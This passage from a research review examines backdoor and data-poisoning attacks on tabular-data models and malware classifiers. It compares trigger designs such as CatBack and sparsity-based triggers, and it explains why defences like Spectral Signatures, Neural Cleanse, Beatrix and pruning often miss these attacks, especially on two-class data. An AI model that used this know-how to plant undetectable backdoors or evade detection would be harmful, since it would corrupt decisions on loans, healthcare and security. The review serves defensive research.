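With σ = 1, *q* = 0.1 and *D* = 5, the variance in this direction is 3.25, which is probably enough to make it the main direction of variation. With *D* = 2, the variance is only 1.36. An ordinary difference between two kinds of clean record could then cause more variation, and the scores would be unrelated to the attack.

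Pleiter and colleagues tested the method on TabNet, using the 64 activations that enter its last layer. In most tests, poisoned records were clearly separate from clean ones. With the in-bounds trigger, the separation was weaker on the forest data, and the two groups overlapped on HIGGS, the particle-physics data. The HIGGS trigger had a baseline trigger rate of nearly 90%, so the backdoor required little change in how the model processed records with the trigger, and *D* in the formula was small.

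Another experiment used triggers built from the values most common in the target class instead of in the whole table. This made poisoned records look more like genuine members of that class, and Spectral Signatures mostly failed to separate the two. On the forest data, some separation remained, but a class that the attacker had not targeted showed a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have suspected the wrong records.

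Tajalli and colleagues report that CatBack evaded the same defence in over 78% of cases, or "more than 75%" in another part of their paper. They don't say what counts as a case. They gave the defender the true poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know, and removed 1.5 times that share of the records. The defence mostly worked on the bank marketing data, their smallest dataset. On the other datasets, it often removed clean records, which lowered the model's accuracy.

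The defence seems to work on triggers that stand out from the target class and to fail on triggers that blend into it, which would explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. Pleiter and colleagues' ordinary triggers put identical values into every poisoned record, which gives the network a distinct group to represent. CatBack's optimiser searches for shifts that make an unattacked model predict the target label, so poisoned records should be close to that class before the backdoor exists. CatBack's trigger resembles the two kinds that also defeated the defence in Pleiter and colleagues' tests.

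The two teams also judged success differently. Pleiter and colleagues plotted the scores with the poisoned records marked, so they could see a separation that a defender without the marks might miss. Tajalli and colleagues checked whether the poisoned records were removed. Removing only some of them may achieve little. On the census data, removing half would reduce the poisoning rate from 2% to about 1%, a rate at which CatBack still succeeded 98.5% of the time on FT-Transformer.

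Neither paper compares the two attacks directly, which would mean running both on the same models and removing the same number of records each time. XGBoost is also missing from the tests because it has no layers of activations to inspect. A lender who wants to use XGBoost could train a neural network on the same table just to look for poisoned records, but this is also untested.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

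A buyer who never sees the training data can't use Spectral Signatures. Neural Cleanse needs only the model and some clean inputs. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all the inputs to that label. In an image classifier without a backdoor, getting the model to label every picture "dog" takes a large change. If one label needs only a small patch, that patch may be the trigger.

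To decide whether a change is suspiciously small, the method compares its size *s* with the median over all labels:

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the median of the labels' distances from the overall median. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor.

Pleiter and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes, which follows from its formula. Suppose the smallest changes for the two labels have sizes 3 and 11. The median is 7, and both sizes are 4 away from it, so the MAD is also 4. The score is 1/1.4826, or about 0.6745. The score would be the same if the sizes were 3 and 1,100, so even an obvious backdoor can't reach a score of 2.

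Tajalli and colleagues nevertheless present CatBack's low scores as evidence of stealth. Four of their five datasets have two classes, and 11 of the 12 backdoored models trained on them scored between 0.66 and 0.68. These scores don't show whether the attack is stealthy. Only the forest data, which have seven classes, can test this. The three backdoored models trained on them scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52, so the defence missed them. One of the unattacked models scored 1.91, closer to the detection threshold than any of these three.

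Beatrix has the same problem in these experiments. It measures how strongly activations occur together, compares the pattern for each label with the pattern for clean records, and computes a similar outlier score. A backdoor should give a score whose natural logarithm exceeds 2. For 11 of the 12 models with two classes, the score was 0.6745, which has a logarithm of −0.394. The underlying distances between patterns ranged from about 15 to 102, but the final score did not reflect these differences. On the forest data, the logarithms were −0.39, −0.04 and 0.11, also well below the threshold.

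Pleiter and colleagues mention a later method by Xiang and colleagues that can handle two classes, but neither team tested it on tabular data. For someone buying a model that predicts repayment or default, a small outlier score from Neural Cleanse or Beatrix is not good evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Tabular data makes this kind of search easier because a defender can try every plausible value in a column. Pleiter and colleagues did this and recorded how the predictions changed. On the forest data, very high elevations controlled the predictions of both the backdoored model and an unattacked one, so a value with this effect does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The backdoored model also assigned every plot to a third forest type when elevation was set to about 500 metres. That is far below any elevation in the data, so the model was probably extrapolating.

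These false alarms disappeared when the trigger was in the slope column, which matters less to the prediction. The search is therefore better at finding triggers in less important columns. Image defences assume that a small change cannot normally control the output, but changing one important column in a table can.

Triggers that span several columns are harder to find. Changing only one of two trigger columns often did not fully activate the backdoor. On the loan data, a single sub-grade value made even an unattacked model predict one class more than 90% of the time, so a search would probably settle on that value instead of the real trigger. The number of tests also grows quickly as the trigger uses more columns. With 100 candidate values per column, the ten numerical columns in the forest data require 1,000 tests for single values, 450,000 for pairs and 120 million for sets of three.

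### Pruning and retraining

Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean records through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and retrains the rest on clean data. This assumes the backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs barely activate, like the trigger filters Gu and colleagues found in their digit classifier.

Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning on an FT-Transformer with a one-column trigger in the forest data. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, which process each column's vector separately, because a one-column trigger doesn't require attention between columns. Pruning the attention layers as well doubled the loss of accuracy on clean data.

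| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After retraining on clean data | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The pruning defence worked, but the share of wrong predictions rose from 4.6% to 7.9%. It also required 20,000 clean records, including 4,000 for validation. The researchers had to remove half of the neurons in the pruned layers, and the attack success rate only began to fall after about 20% had been removed. Clean accuracy fell from the start, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task shared neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they would not know when to stop pruning.

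Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in models attacked with CatBack, then retrained them for five passes through the data. They added a dataset of poker hands with ten classes. Before the defence, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time in every case. Afterwards, the results were:

| Dataset | FT-Transformer: attack success | FT-Transformer: clean accuracy | SAINT: attack success | SAINT: clean accuracy |
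|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Bank marketing | 23.3% | 80.9% | 99.96% | 86.9% |
| Forest cover | 98.7% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 90.6% |
| Credit card | 0.15% | 99.95% | 91.5% | 99.95% |
| HIGGS | 64.0% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Poker hands | 74.9% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 99.96% |

They report that the defence failed in more than 75% of cases. The attack success rate stayed over 60% in nine of the 12 results above, which is exactly 75%. Some of these failures may be partial successes. The target label covers about half of the records in the forest and HIGGS data. If the test included those records, even a model unaffected by the trigger would show an attack success rate of about 50%, not far below the 64.0% and 65.5%.

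Pruning results differed most for FT-Transformer on the forest data, where pruning cut the success rate to 4.2% for the one-column trigger but left it at 98.7% for CatBack. This may be because CatBack can change many columns, so part of the backdoor may depend on attention between columns, and neither team's final procedure prunes the attention layers. Pleiter and colleagues' reason for not pruning those layers applies only to one-column triggers.

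The retraining also differed. Pleiter and colleagues retrained their model until it stopped improving, and it recovered most of its accuracy. The model attacked with CatBack was still 17 percentage points below its earlier accuracy after retraining, so longer retraining might have weakened its backdoor too.

Tajalli and colleagues suggest regular retraining as another defence. When they retrained models on data with columns altered to imitate changes over time, CatBack became much weaker on TabNet. On SAINT, it still succeeded 99.4% of the time on the census data and 91.5% on the forest data. Retraining alone is unlikely to help if the poisoned records remain in the table, because the new model can learn the trigger from them again.

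### Controlling where the data come from

No published backdoor defence seems to be designed specifically for tables, although both teams call for one. Several ordinary precautions should still make the attacks harder, but nobody seems to have tested this, so the effects given below are calculated or inferred.

A lender can check a random sample of labels against its payment records, which would expose a dirty-label attack. If 2% of the labels are false, a sample of 149 records has a 95% chance of including at least one, because

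$$1-0.98^{149}\approx0.95$$

A poisoning rate of 0.01% was enough for one out-of-bounds trigger, and at that rate the lender would have to check about 30,000 records. Real tables also contain honest mistakes, so one false label is only a reason to look further. This check would miss clean-label attacks.

Storing the source of every record helps the lender remove poisoned data. If most of the false labels or repeated combinations come from one supplier, the lender can remove that supplier's records and retrain the model. Without this information, the lender has to identify poisoned records one by one.

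Clipping extreme values would weaken out-of-bounds triggers. Suppose a forest agency replaces every elevation above the 99th percentile of trusted data with that percentile, both in training and when using the model. About 3,700 clean training records would then share the highest value, so 37 poisoned records could no longer create a clear link between that value and aspen. An attacker could still create one with 11,000 poisoned records, but that is 3% of the data instead of 0.01%.

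A hospital could defend against triggers made of missing values by training its model without masks or by replacing each mask with a count of measurements per variable. Either step would hide most of the pattern that the attacker controls, although a trigger that removes every measurement of a variable might still work.

TabPFN and TabICL need checks at every prediction, because their context may have changed since the last one. Nassiri and colleagues, who planted backdoors in this context, suggest checking its origin and contents but tested neither defence. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the source, recording which rows influenced each prediction, and searching the context for copies of the row about to be classified.

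The search for copies would catch Alparslan's attack but not a backdoor, because a backdoor's poisoned rows share only the trigger with the row being classified. Duplicates can also occur without an attack. In one of Nassiri and colleagues' network datasets, about 41% of the original rows were duplicates.

Deleting every duplicate could help an attacker. In Alparslan's experiments, most of the rows still predicted correctly after five false copies were added also had genuine copies in the context. A safer check would flag identical rows with conflicting labels for review. It would also save the version of the table used for each prediction, to keep a record of deleted rows.

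## How much research covers mixed-type data

Papers on backdoor attacks on tabular data usually begin by noting that there is little research on the subject. Pleiter and colleagues wrote that "only a few" researchers had studied these attacks on neural networks for tabular data, and cited two earlier papers. Tajalli and colleagues made the same point in 2025 and cited four, including their own work with Pleiter.

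The remark is fair if it covers only studies that call their data tabular. But security researchers working on malware detection have attacked very similar tables for years. Tables that mix numbers with unordered categories are rare in both groups.

### Eight studies from six groups

Xie and colleagues published the earliest of the eight studies in 2020, using several datasets that were all images except for one of loan records. Joe and colleagues attacked hospital charts in 2021 and 2022. In August 2023, Lv and colleagues included one census experiment in a study mainly of image and text models. Pleiter and colleagues published the first broad comparison of triggers on ordinary tables that November. In *BAD-FM* (2024), Meng, Gong and Chen attacked models that predict clicks on advertisements. Tajalli and colleagues published CatBack in 2025, and Nassiri and colleagues attacked pretrained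 tabular models in 2026.

In the table, "10 + 44" means 10 numerical and 44 categorical columns, counted after the researchers prepared the data. Studies with the same letter share authors.

| Study | Data and column types | Models attacked | Unordered category in trigger | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2020 | Lending Club loans (mixed) | Small neural network | No | A |
| Joe and colleagues, 2021 | Hospital charts (12 continuous, 5 ordered) | Logistic regression, multilayer perceptron, LSTM | No | B |
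| Joe and colleagues, 2022 | The same charts, with masks | Linear model, multilayer perceptron, LSTM, GRU | No | B |
| Lv and colleagues, 2023 | Census (6 + 8) | TabNet | Yes, sex | C |
| Pleiter and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025 | Forest cover (10 + 44), Lending Club (60 + 8), HIGGS (28 + 0), SDSS (41 + 0), synthetic (10 + 0) | TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer, XGBoost, DeepFM | No | D |
| Meng and colleagues, 2024 | Advertising clicks (usually mostly categorical) | DeepFM | Probably | E |
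| Tajalli and colleagues, 2025 | Census (5 + 7), bank marketing (6 + 9), forest cover (10 + 44), credit card (30 + 0), HIGGS (28 + 0) | TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer, XGBoost | Yes | D |
| Nassiri and colleagues, 2026 | Network traffic (75 + 0 and 114 + 0) | TabPFN-2.5, TabICL | No | F |

These studies often reuse the same datasets. Lending Club, HIGGS, the census data and the forest data each appear in two of them, and Lv and colleagues also used the forest data as their substitute dataset. Both hospital attacks target models that predict death in hospital from the same database. Chang and colleagues' survey added a third attack on that task, so the three results are less independent than they look, because all of them depend on patients from one Boston hospital.

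### Fewer categories than the counts suggest

Pleiter and colleagues describe all five of their datasets as having mixed numerical and categorical features, but their overview lists no categorical columns for three of them (HIGGS, SDSS and the synthetic data). Tajalli and colleagues also use five datasets, two of which (HIGGS and credit card) have no categorical columns.

The credit-card data are especially unlike a bank's normal records. To protect customers, the publisher replaced 28 of the 30 columns with principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the original columns. A fraudster can choose how much to spend, but can't directly set one of these sums.

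The forest data's 44 categorical columns are the one-hot cells of only two attributes. Counting attributes instead of cells reduces the categorical total in Tajalli and colleagues' datasets from 60 to

$$7+9+2=18$$

and nearly all of those 18 are in the census and bank marketing data. These two tables have 43,723 rows between them, less than 0.4% of the nearly 12 million rows in the five datasets. They are also the two on which attacks differed most.

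Only three of the eight studies seem to put an unordered category in the trigger. Lv and colleagues did so by hand, in a single experiment. The second study is by Meng and colleagues, whose attack Tajalli and colleagues could not reproduce. The third is CatBack, whose evidence on properly mixed columns comes from two small tables.

Experiments on small tables also need repeated runs. Pleiter and colleagues trained DeepFM five times on the loan data with the same in-bounds trigger and 3% poisoning, and the attack success rate ranged from 81% to 99%. Tajalli and colleagues give one figure per setting, so a ten-point difference between two triggers on the bank data may only reflect variation between runs.

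### Malware classifiers

Many malware classifiers work on ordinary tables. Software first converts each program into a row of features, such as its number of sections or whether it asks for access to a phone's contacts.

Poisoning this table can be easy. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that antivirus companies often train on files that users upload, so an attacker can upload altered ones. Severi, Meyer and colleagues developed this into a clean-label attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021). The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, which the company correctly labels harmless, and later adds it to malware. The attacker chooses the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

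Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, argue that influence on the prediction matters less than empty space. They look for features whose values crowd together, which they measure with the variation ratio

$$VR=1-\frac{f_m}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of values and *f*<sub>m</sub> is how many of them are the most common one. For a continuous feature, they first divide the range into five equal segments and count those. If 9,700 of 10,000 programs fall in one segment, the ratio is 0.03. The attacker prefers features with low ratios, finds the emptiest segment and takes the rarest value that occurs there.

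Using segments changes which value a method chooses. For the number of references to the Windows registry, one of Severi and colleagues' methods chose 77 because it was the rarest value, although most programs have counts in the same segment. Tian and colleagues' method chose 874, which has hardly any programs near it.

They also choose which harmless programs to poison. The best ones to poison are those least like other harmless programs, because a model can't easily predict their labels from the other features and has to use the trigger. This addresses the main weakness of clean-label attacks.

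They tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 numerical features for each Windows program. The training set had 300,000 harmless programs, of which they poisoned 30, or 0.01%. The table gives the share of malware with a four-feature trigger that a neural network still detected. All three attacks used Tian and colleagues' choice of programs to poison.

| Trigger | Detected without poisoning | Detected after poisoning |
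|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, values typical of harmless programs | 43.9% | 55.4% |
| Severi and colleagues, influential features with rare values | 100% | 48.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | 100% | 0.2% |

The column without poisoning shows how often each trigger fools an unattacked model, a baseline that tabular studies often leave out. Tian and colleagues' trigger has a baseline of zero and an attack success rate of 99.8%, so the backdoor clearly causes the errors. The trigger made of typical values already fooled an unattacked model on 56% of the malware, and poisoning so few programs made it less effective.

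Tian and colleagues also attacked a PDF classifier and an Android app classifier. The Android data have 1,507 features, all binary. Binary features leave little room for unusual values, so the attack needed more poisoned apps or a larger trigger. With 10 poisoned apps and a four-feature trigger, the Android classifier still detected 53.4% of the malware. Detection fell to 1.4% when the number of poisoned apps was raised to 1,000, and to 0.5% when the trigger was enlarged to 32 features instead.

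These results are strong, but they provide little evidence about mixed columns because the Windows features are all numbers and the Android features are all yes or no. An app can also request several permissions at once, so the Android features don't have to follow the rule that exactly one cell in a group is 1.

Malware researchers have gone further on the related problem of producing the trigger in a real record. Tian and colleagues found only 35 features of Windows programs that an attacker could set directly. Changing some of these also changes others. For example, adding a section to a program changes its section count and byte frequencies. Removing such features left 16.

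With those 16 features and no access to the victim's data or model, the attack was relatively ineffective against LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, even with up to 6,000 poisoned programs (2% of the number of harmless ones). CatBack succeeded at least 95% of the time on XGBoost at the same nominal rate. But CatBack changes labels, can use every column and starts from the victim's own table, so the comparison doesn't show which of these advantages matters.

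Tian and colleagues' rule for choosing a trigger might work on mixed tables without any special encoding, because it uses only counts. In the census data, 13,193 of 32,561 people are husbands, which gives the relationship column a ratio of 0.59, the share of people with any other value. About nine in ten people come from the United States, so the country column has a ratio of about 0.1. An attacker following the rule would choose the country column and set it to a very rare value. This trigger would be a useful comparison for CatBack.

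The malware work also includes a defence made for feature tables. Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences. Five failed, and the others either damaged the model or worked only on some datasets. They propose compressing the feature space to remove its nearly empty regions. This made the model more robust and made some of the failed defences effective. Compression resembles clipping extreme values, but it also removes gaps inside a column's range. Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues tested it.

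*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a more selective attack on malware classifiers. According to Tian and colleagues, it lets only chosen families of malware escape detection. Joe and colleagues similarly tried to restrict their attack to heavier patients.

### Network traffic and advertising clicks

Network intrusion detectors also classify rows, each of which summarises a connection or a stretch of traffic. Nassiri and colleagues kept only the numerical inputs and removed eight columns that could each classify more than 97% of records alone. The task remained very easy, with clean accuracy above 99% for all three models they tested.

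Poisoning 10 of 2,000 rows from N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, gave attack success rates of 100% on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL. Nassiri and colleagues themselves say that broader claims require harder and more varied tables. The older NSL-KDD dataset would be a better test of mixed types because it records protocol, service and connection status as categories, alongside numerical columns.

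Advertising data come closer to the problem. A typical record contains the advertisement shown, the site it appeared on and the kind of device, and some of these columns have thousands of categories. DeepFM, the model that Meng and colleagues attacked, learns a list of numbers called an embedding for each category, so it doesn't impose a false order on the categories.

According to Tajalli and colleagues, Meng and colleagues choose their trigger columns by the average size of the embedding weights. Rare values may work in these columns because a rare category appears in few clean records, so a handful of poisoned ones can largely determine its embedding. But choosing the columns with the largest weights may raise the baseline trigger rate.

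### Who was first

Pleiter and colleagues claim to present the first comprehensive analysis of backdoors in neural networks for tabular data. They need the word "comprehensive" because Xie and colleagues had already attacked neural networks trained on loan data, and Joe and colleagues had attacked networks trained on hospital records.

They also claim to be the first to attack transformer-based models for tables, and they count TabNet as one. But Lv and colleagues had presented a backdoor in TabNet three months earlier, so the claim holds only for SAINT and FT-Transformer.

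Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds trigger is new only in that it combines values that are common individually but never occur together. Severi and colleagues had already built triggers from values found in real programs, and Tian and colleagues did the same in August 2023. Severi and colleagues had also tried a clean-label attack on a feature table in 2021, before Pleiter and colleagues did.

Lv and colleagues claim the first data-free backdoor in a tabular classifier, and there is no obvious earlier example. Tajalli and colleagues make a more careful claim about categorical features, which they say earlier attacks "mostly neglected", wording that allows for exceptions such as Lv and Meng. Their attack, CatBack, adds a trigger that an optimiser computes over numerical and categorical features together.

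Some of this confusion comes from researchers not reading each other's work. Neither Pleiter's group nor Tajalli's cites Severi or Tian. As a result, two groups separately discovered that a column with tightly packed values makes a good trigger. Tajalli and colleagues compared CatBack with a trigger made of the most common values, which did very badly on the census data. That trigger is close to the opposite of what Tian and colleagues recommend.

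### Why there is so little work

One explanation is that people still use decision trees more than neural networks for tabular data, as Pleiter and colleagues note. Most backdoor research concerns neural networks, and many of its tools need gradients or activations, which decision trees don't have.

The lack of gradients in tree models explains the shortage of optimised triggers better than the shortage of experiments. An attacker needs no gradient to write three fixed values into a table, and Pleiter and colleagues' attack reached 100% success on XGBoost in most tests. The exceptions suggest there is more to learn about trees. An out-of-bounds trigger reached 96% on HIGGS with 1% poisoning, and a clean-label attack reached only 83% on the forest data with 40% of the target class poisoned.

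Privacy is another likely reason, and it helps explain why researchers keep using the same few tables. But it doesn't explain why so many of those tables are purely numerical, because the census and bank marketing data, which are mixed-type, are public too.

Some researchers are probably also discouraged because, without an agreed measure of stealth, it is hard to show that a new trigger for tables improves on an old one.

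Malware researchers have partly avoided this problem by checking whether the altered program still runs. Tian and colleagues built real programs with their trigger and tested them in an emulated environment. A study of loans could similarly check whether the lender's application form accepts the altered record. This would rule out impossible triggers without requiring a universal formula, though it would not measure stealth.

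Habits from image research seem to best explain why researchers neglect categorical data in particular. Image methods need the least adaptation on a table like HIGGS, where every column is numeric. Researchers also like to check their models against published accuracies, which favours datasets already used in benchmarks. Neither habit gives them a reason to collect tables with difficult categories.

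### Recent work and real systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have expanded the range of models tested more than the range of column types. Apart from those in CatBack, the datasets they added are all numerical: SDSS, Nassiri and colleagues' network traffic data, and the 30 datasets Alparslan used for an attack without a trigger.

CatBack's test on Vertex AI, a commercial Google service, is the closest these studies come to a real-world case. The researchers used public data, planted the trigger themselves and did not attack a system that anyone was using. Incident reports might not show how often such attacks happen in practice, because victims have little reason to investigate a model if the backdoor leaves its accuracy on clean data unchanged.
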